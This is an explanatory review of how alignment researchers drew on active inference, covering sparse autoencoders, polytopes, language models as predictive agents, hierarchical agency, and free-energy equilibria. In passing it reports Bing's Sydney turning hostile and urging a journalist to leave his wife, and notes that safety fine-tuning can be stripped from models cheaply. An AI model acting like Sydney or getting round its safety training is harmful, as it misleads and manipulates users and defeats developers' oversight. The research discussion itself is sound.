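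Testing methods on synthetic data also carried over. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses data with known features to diagnose faults in sparse autoencoders before researchers try them on large models.

### Polytopes

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) questioned whether directions were the right units. If features are directions, scaling up an activation should strengthen a feature without changing its meaning. But when they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

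They proposed looking at regions of input space instead. In a network with ReLU neurons, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. All inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons lie in one region, called a polytope, where the whole network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ by one neuron, so the network treats inputs in them similarly. A feature might then be a group of nearby polytopes.

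They tested three predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Small regions have a single meaning, even where directions have several | Most clusters of nearby activations had one meaning, but so did many directions found by a standard method |
| More boundaries lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class | True in a trained network but not an untrained one, though the difference was small |
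| Scaling an activation changes the predicted class where boundaries are dense | Partly true, since many class changes also happened where boundaries were sparse |

Black and colleagues were unsure whether these gains justified giving up the simplicity of directions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version objected that researchers who study directions already allow for non-linear steps, and read the directions again after each one. The commenter added that even a random ReLU network divides its inputs into polytopes, so the existence of polytopes doesn't show that they are helpful units. The polytope idea has had much less influence than sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues devote much of a chapter of their survey to sparse autoencoders but include no section on polytopes.

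This study is also the weakest evidence about Millidge's skills, because he is ninth of its eleven authors and it appeared on the forum on 23 September 2022, the month he joined Conjecture. He wasn't committed to the polytope view either. A reader asked how the SVD study, which relies on directions, fitted with polytopes, and its authors agreed that it didn't really fit and said they were trying several perspectives.

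### What came from active inference

None of the three studies uses expected free energy, fixed priors or Markov blankets. The closest connection is in the mathematics of sparse autoencoders. Suppose an activation *y* is a combination of features plus random noise, and large feature strengths are improbable. The generative model then gives

$$-\ln p(y,c) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|y-Dc\|^2 + \lambda\|c\|_1 + \text{constant}$$

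where *σ²* is the variance of the noise and *λ* sets how improbable large strengths are. Apart from scaling and the constant, this is the autoencoder's objective. It is also what variational free energy becomes, up to a constant, when the belief is a single best guess. The encoder performs amortised inference, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the usual drawback, which is that it can do worse than a separate search for each activation.

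Millidge knew this mathematics well from his PhD, but it didn't originate in active inference. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published their work on sparse coding in 1996, about a decade before Friston proposed the free energy principle. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge justify their method by citing sparse coding research and a proof from a textbook on high-dimensional data. They also draw partly on neuroscience, citing Whittington's work on how brains and networks separate features.

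| Skill | Where Millidge used it | Other ways to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra | SVD study | Almost any machine-learning PhD |
| Training neural networks | Sparse autoencoders, Zyphra's models | Almost any machine-learning PhD |
| Variational inference | Background to sparse autoencoders | A PhD on probabilistic machine learning |
| Theories of how brains represent things | Background to all three studies | A PhD in computational neuroscience |
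| Expected free energy and the physics of the free energy principle | No clear use in these studies | Mainly active inference |

When the sparse autoencoder study came out, an Anthropic researcher commented that researchers there had been working on very similar things, including tests on synthetic data. Active inference was evidently not necessary for having the idea or carrying it out. Consistent with this, Millidge's CV lists reinforcement learning, language models, variational inference and predictive coding as areas of expertise, but not active inference.

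The theory may still have mattered for Millidge personally by motivating him. Another subject could have taught him the same skills, but predictive coding and the free energy principle held his interest long enough for him to finish a PhD. This doesn't mean the theory supplied the methods he used at Conjecture.

### The same skills at Zyphra

Zyphra's research is mostly capability work, which aims to make AI systems perform better or cost less to build and run. Millidge says the company studies model architectures, data, training systems and long-term memory.

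Several of Zyphra's models combine attention with state-space models, which keep a compact running summary of a text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. This reduces the computation needed to process long texts. The Zamba2 models of 2024, with roughly one, three and seven billion parameters, are hybrids of this kind. Zyphra also built and released Zyda-2, a training dataset of five trillion tokens, along with the tools for filtering it and removing duplicates. In 2025 it described training a large language model entirely on AMD's chips and networking, which Millidge says nobody had done before at that scale. ZAYA1-8B followed in 2026. Zyphra handled all its training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and Millidge reports that the model outperformed all others of its size at the time.

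Neuroscience is easier to recognise in some of this work than in the SVD study. Millidge studied associative memory at Oxford, and in 2026 he co-wrote *Hybrid Associative Memories*, which describes a model with two kinds of memory. A state-space model processes most of the text and passes only the tokens it predicts poorly to an attention mechanism, which needs more computation. In predictive coding, the brain also saves effort by passing on only what it failed to predict. The similarity suggests that the idea came from neuroscience but doesn't prove it, because data compression works on the same principle. Zyphra has also trained models on recordings of brain activity.

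Millidge's clearest contribution to alignment is the sparse autoencoder study. Sharkey, one of its three authors, later estimated that it had saved the wider research programme on superposition between 0.1 and 4 months. That would be a good result for a short interim report, but it is an author's own estimate, and all three share the credit. The other two interpretability studies had less visible influence, and none of the 14 papers Millidge lists for 2026 appears to be about alignment.

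Whether Millidge's years at Zyphra helped or hurt AI safety is more controversial. Many alignment researchers worry that faster progress in capabilities leaves less time to make AI safe, and on that view the harm from his work there could outweigh the good from his earlier alignment work. But Zyphra's language models are small by current standards, and safety researchers can use the data it releases. Millidge had also long wanted to start a company, so he might have ended up building models anyway. In that case, his time in alignment was still a gain, though a temporary one.

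## What did alignment researchers who turned to active inference take from it?

Many proposals for aligning AI involve inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Kulveit thought these proposals relied on an unrealistic model of people, and he used active inference to propose a different one in a 2018 forum post, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. He was therefore interested in the theory at least five years before his paper on language models.

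### A mind with many parts

In Kulveit's model, which builds on active inference, motivation comes from something like subprograms. Each one tracks a variable, predicts a desirable value for it, and signals an error when the actual value differs. The variable can be as simple as hunger or as complicated as social status. People are conscious of only a small part of this activity, and much of their conscious thought goes into dealing with others and justifying their own behaviour.

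He called the model a best guess with large uncertainty and gave no numerical probabilities, but said he would choose it if he could place only one bet. He warned that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience and might be making basic mistakes. He was more confident in the research questions he drew from the model, and in the broader idea that utility functions are not a natural description of human motivation.

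In this model a goal is a kind of prediction, so it is hard to separate what people want from what they believe. In Kulveit's example, someone who strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that cause the failure, because this reduces prediction error. An AI that infers goals from behaviour could conclude that the person wants to fail.

A commenter replied that predictive processing isn't needed to find this problem, because ordinary expected utility theory already has it. In the version developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, different combinations of beliefs and values can produce exactly the same preferences. Here is an invented example:

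| | Good result | Neutral result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% likely, worth 1 | 50% likely, worth 0 | 25% likely, worth −1 |
| Ben | 37.5% likely, worth 0.67 | 50% likely, worth 0 | 12.5% likely, worth −2 |

Ben is more optimistic than Ana but minds a bad result more. Suppose both learn that the result won't be neutral. Ana now thinks good and bad are equally likely, so the result's average value to her is 0. Ben thinks a good result is three times as likely as a bad one, but to him the bad one is three times as bad as the good one is good, so his average is also 0. They would rank every other piece of news about the result in the same order too, so you can't tell from their preferences which of them is more optimistic.

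The commenter was right that the difficulty is more general than Kulveit's model. Active inference adds a possible cause. Besides changing which option looks best, a pessimistic belief may push people towards the outcome they expect. The post gives no experimental evidence that people work this way.

Kulveit also worried that people contain conflicting parts. He thought utility functions might describe these parts better than the whole person, whose decisions result from the parts interacting. He compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player may have consistent preferences but the sequence of joint outcomes generally doesn't maximise anything.

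If a person's mind has conflicting parts, it is unclear what an AI should align with. If the AI learns from what people approve of, it learns only from the parts that prevailed over the others. If it asks questions, it can influence the answer, because different wordings draw answers from different parts. It could instead model the whole person, including the conflicts, but with more computing power some parts of that model might grow stronger than others. Or it could try to do what the person wants it to do, which leaves much of the problem to the AI and may have several consistent solutions.

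Studying one person may not be enough to learn what they want. If much of what they want depends on their guesses about four close friends, it may be easier to study all five together. Kulveit suggested research on "inverse game theory", which means inferring people's aims from how they interact.

The same commenter was more optimistic about conflicting parts. If a mind is a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, an AI could look for a fair way to divide benefits among them. But someone would have to identify the parts and decide how much each counts. Millidge's voting proposal had the same problem with groups of voters.

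### Language models as unusual active inference agents

In 2023 Kulveit applied the theory to AI systems themselves. He supplied most of the ideas for an April forum post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, and Rose Hadshar did most of the writing. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov turned some of the post into a workshop paper, *Predictive Minds* (2023). They argued that language models fit active inference fairly well, except that the models mostly can't perceive the results of their own actions.

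| Active inference | Language model | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model of sensory input | Network that predicts text | Closely |
| Sensory input | Training text | Closely, but the text has no single time, place or point of view |
| Learning from prediction error | Reducing the training loss | Closely |
| Action | Text that people read, publish or act on | Partly, because most effects are indirect |
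| Seeing the results of an action at once | Training a new model about once a year | Poorly |
| Fixed priors | Nothing similar after pretraining, though later training fixes some beliefs | Poorly |

The last row comes from Kulveit's interview on AXRP. The others are the main points of the paper.

The match on learning is easy to state. In pretraining, a language model with weights *θ* learns to minimise

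$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}[-\ln p_\theta(o)]$$

where *D* is the training text. This is the average surprisal of the text. A language model predicts one token at a time, so it can calculate surprisal directly and doesn't need variational free energy as an upper bound. A commenter on the April post pointed out a related difference. The internal states of most active inference models represent a probability distribution, and it isn't obvious that a language model's do, even though it outputs probabilities. So the comparison works better for predictive processing in general than for the particular mathematics of active inference.

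Active inference offers an account of hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. Some neuroscientists describe human perception as a hallucination that the senses keep under control. Language models learn under much stranger conditions, which Kulveit and his co-authors compare to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to a different year, place and speaker. A listener who hears a character draw a sword and threaten heretics can't tell whether this is history, fantasy or a video game, and has to take all three seriously. On this view, we should expect some hallucination from a model that learns to predict text with so little context.

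They suggested that developers could present training documents in a more orderly context and help a model distinguish its own words from other people's. Without help making that distinction, a model that invents an expert then treats the invention as evidence. They compared this to the delusion of control, a psychiatric symptom in which people feel that something else is causing their movements.

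### What should happen when the loop closes

Kulveit and his co-authors count a language model's outputs as actions because they change the world, including the text that future models learn from. People publish the outputs, carry out plans that a model suggested, and pick up ideas and phrases from it. The training text then depends on the model:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D(\theta)}[-\ln p_\theta(o)]$$

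The loss can now fall either because the model fits the text better or because the text becomes more like the model's predictions. Ordinary training optimizes only the fit, because the training algorithm treats the text as fixed. Any pressure to change the text has to come from repeated rounds of training. In the April post's example, a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people copy the explanation into papers and blogs, and the next round of training reinforces whatever computation produced it. According to the post, none of this requires the model to want anything.

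A simple calculation suggests that the strength of the pull depends on how much readers adopt the model's usage. Suppose people use a certain phrase 50% of the time when it would fit, and a model uses it 60% of the time. People write four fifths of the next model's training text, the current model writes the rest, and the next model copies the phrase's frequency in that text. If people don't change their habits, the next model uses the phrase 52% of the time and the one after that 50.4%, so the effect dies out. But if people move halfway towards the current model's usage before writing each new batch of text, people and models both end up using it about 56% of the time.

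*Predictive Minds* lists three ways a model's outputs could feed back into its training, from the loosest loop to the tightest. Developers could train on web text that includes the model's earlier outputs, fine-tune it on its conversations with users, or update it continuously as it works. The paper predicts that models would then become more like agents, learn more about themselves, and tend to change the world to match their predictions.

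The prediction about self-knowledge rests on a thought experiment in which a person sees only the feeds from dozens of security cameras and has to work out which figure on the screens is them. Knowing their own hair colour helps, but waving a hand works much better. Unlike a system that only observes, a system that acts needs to represent itself as a cause.

The April post gives a confidence level for each step: "confident" for the claim that the outputs count as actions, "moderately confident" for the loop and how it could close, and "speculative" for what would follow.

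### Filan's two objections

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, questioned whether action and perception are one process. A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire, which philosophers call a difference in "direction of fit". Filan imagined someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup and has a picture nearby of their own hand holding it. They could reduce the prediction error by looking at the picture, but they pick up the cup instead.

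Kulveit replied that the difference lies at the edge of the nervous system. If muscles couldn't contract and only reported their position, the brain would predict those reports just as it predicts signals from the eyes. If the muscles could also contract a little, so that a muscle at 0.6 of full contraction moved towards a predicted 0.75, the sensor would become an actuator with hardly any change to the brain's machinery. He also said that a still picture wouldn't fool a good model of the world, but a convincing illusion can. In the rubber hand experiments, people watch someone stroke a fake hand while an assistant strokes their hidden real one, and they start to treat the fake hand as their own.

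This answer works well for muscles and fits Adams, Shipp and Friston's account of spinal reflexes, but it doesn't settle which predictions the brain should revise and which it should make true. Active inference handles that with precision and fixed priors, so it still distinguishes beliefs from desires, but by how firmly the system holds a prediction. Kulveit accepts that the two blur somewhat. He expects people to be prone to wishful thinking, which he thinks could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued.

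Filan also objected that the loop is already closed, because each token a language model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. Kulveit partly agreed, but compared this to a short-term memory that is never stored. The model's deepest representations of the world come from pretraining, when its outputs had no effect on the text it was trained on, and he guessed that it would be hard for a model to learn cause and effect properly afterwards.

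A commenter on the April post raised the same issue and noted that the token loop is odd because a language model writes directly into its own input, whereas an animal acts on its surroundings and waits to see what happens. The model acts on something outside itself only in cases such as asking a question that a user then answers.

Filan also doubted that fine-tuning gives a model anything like fixed priors, since people could remove the safety training from large models for under $100. Kulveit agreed that humans are different, because a person's fixed priors are there from the start and influence everything learned later. Fine-tuning patches a model that has already learned about the world, so its effects are much shallower.

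### How the predictions look in 2026

Kulveit and his co-authors expected developers to close the loop deliberately, for commercial reasons, and they were right. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, so what it observes depends on what it did. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts also updates its weights based on the results. Kulveit's answer to Filan, that the loop doesn't affect how a model learns, is out of date for models trained this way. *The Missing Reward* (2025), which approaches the subject from active inference, discusses a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton to go further and let agents learn continuously from their own experience.

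The bolder prediction was that models would develop a drive to change the world from prediction error alone, without anyone trying to make them more like agents. Today's agents don't confirm this, because developers deliberately rewarded them for completing tasks, which is a simpler explanation of why they pursue those tasks. Testing the prediction would require a model trained only to predict, on data that included the consequences of its own outputs.

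There is some evidence for the slow loop through published text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing Chat displayed in early 2023. Conversations with Sydney spread on social media and in the news, and so entered training data. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, later produced similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The episode supports the claim that a model's outputs can shape later models, though these outputs spread largely because journalists and users found Sydney fascinating.

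Kulveit also used the slow loop to explain why many models said they were ChatGPT. So much text about AI assistants mentions ChatGPT that it is a reasonable guess for a model with little other information. The confusion seems to have continued, since *Some models don't identify with their official name*, from March 2026, links to the April post. This complicates the prediction about self-knowledge, because more text from language models gives a model more information about language models in general but may mislead it about which one it is. For a model to learn that, the loop has to carry information about that particular model.

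*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests self-knowledge more directly. Researchers added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an injected "thought". When they chose the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The models reported the injected thought before the concept had affected their writing, so they couldn't have worked it out by reading their own answers.

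Kulveit's group tried a stricter version with an openly available model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a fixed conversation. They removed it before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through what it had stored about the earlier text. When asked without any added explanation, the model almost always denied that anything had happened, with a 0.3% probability of answering "yes" after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how such introspection could work, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

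The signal was often present even when the answer was "no". It appeared around layer 48 of the model's 64, grew stronger until about layer 60, and faded sharply just before the output. With the best prompt, the researchers could also identify, much better than chance, which of nine concepts they had injected. They identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

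Some of the results are puzzling. Detection was most accurate, at 84%, when a vague question followed a passage of meaningless filler. Injection also shifted answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on some unrelated questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

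These studies show that models can have some access to their own internal states, and that asking them may not reveal it. They provide little evidence about whether acting in the world produces self-knowledge, because neither compares models with looser and tighter loops. Detecting an altered activation is also different from recognising oneself on a security camera. The methods in *Latent Introspection* come from interpretability, so even Kulveit's group could study the question without active inference.

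### Did alignment researchers reinvent predictive processing?

The best test of Kulveit's claim about reinvention is *Simulators*, an influential forum essay by the writer Janus. It describes a model such as GPT as a simulator that can imitate many characters without being any of them. The April post translates the essay's terms into those of active inference, so that a simulator becomes a generative model, the loss on training text becomes prediction error, and the next token becomes a sensory input. Kulveit found it hard to see any deep conceptual difference between the two accounts.

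In a reply to the post, Janus largely accepted the translation and said they hadn't known about active inference or predictive processing when writing *Simulators*. This is unusually direct evidence that Janus reinvented the ideas independently, though both sides could have drawn on a common source. Machine learning already had generative models and learning by prediction, and someone who studied GPT closely could arrive at the idea of a simulator without any neuroscience. The translation is looser in places. For the distinction between a simulator and its characters, the post offers only the observation that people probably simulate other people's minds.

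Active inference clearly added attention to action. Kulveit worried that people were basing safety ideas on the assumption that models only predict. He argued that pure prediction is unstable, because a predictor whose outputs affect its inputs will tend to become an agent. Even this wasn't entirely new in alignment. Janus compared it to the Predict-O-Matic, an older thought experiment about a machine that makes its forecasts come true. So Kulveit was right about the overlap, but alignment researchers wouldn't necessarily have got much further by reading Friston first.

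In the exchange, Janus also wondered whether one could align a model by giving it the fixed belief that everything will turn out well by human standards, then letting it act to make the belief true. Janus admitted that this would still require solving the whole alignment problem. Kulveit's version was an agent that cares about a person's predictions coming true and firmly expects the person to like the result. Both leave open how to specify what people would like, which is the old problem of where fixed priors come from.

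Alignment writers used the argument, and were still linking to it between 2024 and July 2026 in posts on the psychology of language models, AI identity and self-prediction. One reader who nominated it for LessWrong's annual review wrote that it seemed obvious by then but hadn't when it was published.

### Why hierarchical agency has no theory

Kulveit's concern with conflicting parts grew into his most ambitious project, a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts something as an agent if it has a short and useful description in terms of beliefs and desires. By this test, a company, its departments and its employees can all be agents.

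Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two companies or two people. Kulveit thinks no comparable theory exists for the relation between a whole and its parts. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a 2024 conversation with Claude that he published as an introduction to the idea, he sets three requirements for such a theory. The whole and the parts must be the same kind of mathematical object, these objects must have something like goals and beliefs, and the theory must be able to describe real situations, including conflict between levels.

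Existing theories fail at least one of these requirements. Social choice theory combines people's preferences into a decision, but the decision isn't an agent that can want something from the voters. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames formalism can divide an agent into parts, but its objects have no goals. In markets, influence runs both ways, since traders set prices and prices change what traders do. But buying and selling is only a small part of how people or departments affect each other, and weak traders may lose everything.

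The gap matters in cases like a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing, so in a model based only on their current preferences, they agree perfectly with the cult. Yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to it. A good theory would distinguish a cult from a happy family, where belonging to the group makes each member more capable.

Kulveit finds active inference promising because it expresses everything as roughly one type of thing, beliefs, and lets predictions flow in both directions between levels. A company that wants loyal staff could be modeled as an agent that predicts loyal staff and acts to make the prediction true. This would let researchers express the company's desire formally, but to determine when such influence is harmful, they would also need a measure of how much agency each level has. His group has since worked on a narrower problem, interactions between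 agents with limited rationality, in *Free-Energy Equilibria*.

This bears on alignment because AI systems receive conflicting instructions from developers, users and governments. Kulveit's example is Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which told a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. This embarrassed Microsoft but gave the journalist a famous story, so Sydney had arguably served one of the wishes it could infer. Kulveit thinks that without a theory of how to combine conflicting wishes, people can call almost any result aligned with something.

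One commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* asked if the important question was still whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit answered that "top" doesn't mean most powerful, since a university's tea appreciation society is made up of students but has far less power than they do. The same commenter observed that economists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of a complex system but rely on many other tools to understand the whole. This may be the more serious objection, because Kulveit hopes for an advance comparable to game theory and calls the project a moonshot.

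### Does *Gradual Disempowerment* use active inference?

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about the same kind of system, such as a company, state or culture made up of people and, increasingly, AI. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because the systems can't function without them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments will have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content, and people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power.

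The authors compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Kulveit had made the same comparison on AXRP in 2024, while explaining why hierarchical agency matters. Filan replied that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and still democratic. Kulveit thought this was because both countries had good institutions before the revenue came, and said he expected only a tendency.

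The paper never mentions active inference or free energy. Its arguments come from economics, political science and the study of cultural evolution. It calls for research on "ecosystem alignment" that draws on systems ecology, institutional economics and complexity science. It does cite Millidge, but for an essay on how English landowners lost power to industrialists. Active inference may have helped Kulveit notice the problem, since he was already using it to think about agents made of agents, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on the theory being right.

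### Leventov on beliefs before goals

In his April 2023 post *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, Leventov took a more radical lesson from the theory, arguing that alignment researchers pay too much attention to goals. The future states in an active inference agent's plans are only predictions, even though they look like goals, and the agent may drop them at any step.

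He concluded that people should try to align an AI's generative model with their own. He divided the model roughly into methodology (how to reason, including about ethics), science (how the world works) and facts (what state the world is in). Methodology matters most, because agents that reason in the same way can come to agree on the science, and then on the facts. Agents that agree on all three should arrive at the same plans, so their goals would not need to be aligned separately.

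Leventov gives the example of asking an AI to make people happy. The request depends on a theory of what happiness is, a way of finding out whether people have it, and an ethical view about whether other animals count. If the AI differs from people on any of these, it may do something terrible while following the instruction. This is a good argument that shared goals are not enough for alignment, but Leventov's further claim that shared beliefs are enough is much harder to defend.

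A commenter imagined two copies of an agent in a place with resources for only one, where they would have to compete despite having identical models of the world. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat and said he should have paid more attention to game theory. He had already recognised a similar limit in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*. He argued there that agents designed to store their beliefs explicitly would also store their goals explicitly, since their goals are beliefs. But he added that the agents might still collude unless the rules of their environment gave them no reason to, and he left open whether such an environment is possible.

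The caveat weakens the original argument more than he suggests in his reply. The two copies can agree on every fact, including that only one of them will survive. They will still fight if each prefers "I survive", because "I" refers to a different agent for each copy, but they can toss a coin if each prefers "one of us survives". Only their preferences differ between the two cases, and agreeing about science or facts would not remove that difference. Leventov could reply that his methodology includes ethics, and that agents with the same impartial ethics would toss the coin. But then aligning their beliefs already includes aligning what they want, so the problem of goals remains.

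## What have the two groups produced together?

The objection to Leventov's argument was that two agents can agree on every fact and still fight. Game theory, the usual way to study such conflicts, normally assumes perfectly rational players. Active inference describes agents that plan with imperfect models, but it had no general theory of strategy. In 2024, members of Kulveit's group and several active inference researchers tried to combine the two.

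Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues presented the theory in *Free-Energy Equilibria* (2024) at a workshop on human feedback and AI alignment. Among them, Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak came from the alignment group in Prague, and Da Costa and Heins came from active inference. David Hyland came from neither field. He was writing a doctorate at Oxford on incentives among many agents, supervised by two co-authors, Michael Wooldridge and Julian Gutierrez. A chapter of his thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is based on the paper and develops the theory further.

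### The cost of changing a habit

The theory starts with a single agent. The agent has a habitual policy, *π₀*, and can switch to a better one, *π*, but working out and adopting the new policy takes effort. It therefore maximises its expected utility minus a cost for moving away from the habit:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[U(h)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}[Q(h;\pi)\,\|\,Q(h;\pi_0)]$$

Here *h* is a whole history of states, observations and actions, *U* is the agent's utility, and *Q* is its forecast of what will happen under each policy. *β* measures rationality. The higher it is, the less weight the agent gives to keeping its habits.

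Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues (2024), in *Path Divergence Objective*, presented this single-agent model at a separate workshop on neuroscience and AI. One can rewrite the formula in the style of active inference by turning the utility into a distribution over preferred histories, $\tilde P(h) \propto \exp(\beta U(h))$. The agent then minimises

$$G = \mathrm{KL}[Q(h;\pi)\,\|\,\tilde P(h)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln Q(h;\pi_0)]$$

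The first term compares what the agent predicts with what it prefers. The second penalises histories that would be improbable if the agent kept to its habit.

The simplest case is a single choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\exp(\beta u(a))$$

If the agent starts by choosing at random, it picks the better option 73% of the time with *β* = 1 and 95% of the time with *β* = 3. The rounded figures below show why it doesn't always pick the better one.

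| Rationality | Policy | Expected payoff | Cost of changing | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Better option 73% of the time | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 1 | Always the better option | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Choose at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Better option 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 3 | Always the better option | 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

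Habits can outweigh a clear advantage. An agent that used to pick the better option only 10% of the time now picks it 23% of the time with *β* = 1 and 69% with *β* = 3.

The full model reduces exactly to this formula when each agent makes one choice. In a longer problem, an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done uses a similar rule at each step, but it replaces the immediate payoff with a forecast of future payoffs minus future costs. The time needed to compute that forecast grows exponentially with the number of steps.

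### Does the agent explore?

Active inference's main contribution to reinforcement learning had been a reward for information, so it matters whether the joint model keeps it. Hyland proves that, under a condition on the agent's preferences, the divergence between predictions and preferences contains such a reward. But the complete objective is still utility minus a penalty for changing. If the agent's model of the world is fixed, that penalty depends only on its policies. So unless its utility already rewards learning, the agent seeks information only when the information will help it gain more utility.

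Hyland's simulations of the T-maze are consistent with this. The correct arm was worth 1 and the wrong one −4, and the agent had two moves. Looking at the cue and then choosing correctly earns 1 minus the penalty for looking, so looking is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 1. As *β* increased, the new agent's behaviour approached this optimum. A planner based on a sophisticated version of expected free energy kept looking at the cue at penalties up to 1.5, even though penalties above 1 gave it a net loss.

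The joint objective therefore has the same form as the control-as-inference objective. Because its reward and penalty are both explicit, it is easier to justify than expected free energy, but it lacks the separate drive to explore. Active inference's influence is clearer in the collaboration's explicit world models and software. The researchers ran the simulations by extending pymdp, the library whose development Heins had led.

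### When several agents choose at once

In a game, each agent's payoff also depends on what the others do. Each agent *i* has its own utility, level of rationality and habit, and its own forecast of the world and the other agents. A set of policies is a free-energy equilibrium if no agent can lower its own objective by changing its policy alone:

$$G_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) \le G_i(\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) \quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and alternative } \hat\pi_i$$

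Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium uses the same test with expected utility alone. Another version covers agents that coordinate through a shared signal, such as a mediator's advice, and decide whether to follow it before hearing it.

In an invented prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one extra point whatever the other does, so players who start at random defect 73% of the time with *β* = 1 and 95% with *β* = 3.

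| | *β* = 1 | *β* = 3 | Perfect rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating in equilibrium | 27% | 5% | 0% |
| Average payoff in equilibrium | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Chance of cooperating if they minimise the sum of their objectives | 88% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Average payoff if they minimise the sum | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3 |

More rational players do worse in equilibrium in this game because they are better at exploiting each other. Hyland and colleagues also proposed studying cooperation by comparing the equilibrium with what agents would do if they minimised free energy jointly, which the lower half of the table illustrates. In this game, the gap between the two grows as the players become more rational. The thesis chapter doesn't develop this comparison.

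### What the researchers proved

Hyland proves that as every agent's rationality grows without limit, free-energy equilibria can approach only Nash equilibria, or the corresponding coordinated equilibria if the agents share a signal. In games where everyone chooses once, free-energy equilibria always exist and are the same as logit quantal response equilibria weighted by the players' habits. Economists already used quantal response equilibria to describe players who make mistakes, so the new part is the extension to longer games where players see only part of what is happening.

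The single-agent formula also predates the collaboration. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that an agent using it acts as if it faced an imaginary adversary who can make its options worse but is penalised for doing so. The adversary's best strategy is to make the agent indifferent among its options, like a player who randomises in a Nash equilibrium. In the acknowledgements, Hyland credits Pedro Ortega with laying the foundation for this half of the thesis.

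Hyland leaves open whether an equilibrium always exists in longer games, partly because he considers the space of policies infinite-dimensional. He may be too cautious here, because the chapter assumes a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations. A policy is therefore a finite table that gives the probability of each action after each possible sequence of observations.

A more important limit is that the results assume all the agents know the game, including each other's utilities and policies, and don't revise their models of the world. According to the 2024 abstract, the framework can handle agents with biased or incorrect models. It can represent such agents, but the theorems don't cover how they will behave.

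The thesis also outlines how someone might design incentives for agents like these. A designer can give them information, change their rewards or alter their environment. Suppose an agent with *β* = 1 has no preference between two options, and an employer wants it to choose one of them 95% of the time. The employer has to add about 2.9 to that option's payoff if the agent starts out choosing at random, but about 5.1 if it used to choose that option only 10% of the time. A perfectly rational agent would switch for any positive amount. Hyland presents the work on incentive design as preliminary and leaves open how badly incentives can fail if the designer wrongly assumes perfect rationality.

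The theory doesn't yet give Kulveit the account he wanted of agents made of other agents. All the players in it are on the same level, and Hyland says that how a group comes to have coherent beliefs and desires of its own is largely unsolved. The model lets an agent have preferences about what other agents see and do, so it could represent a company that wants loyal staff, but someone still has to decide in advance that the company is an agent.

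### Learning another agent's model

Three of the same researchers also wrote about alignment directly. Hyland's list of joint work includes a 2024 paper on aligned AI by Da Costa, Gavenčiak, Hyland, Friston and four others. Da Costa did part of the work while visiting the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf. Gavenčiak is the link to Kulveit's group, since Kulveit is not an author.

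They propose that an AI should learn a good model of the world that includes a good model of people's preferences. Most learning systems adjust the numbers in a model whose general form a designer chose. In structure learning, the system also has to work out which hidden things exist and how they affect each other. To predict a game of pool, for example, it could learn one simple equation for a ball rolling freely, another for a ball bouncing off a wall, and a variable that switches between them.

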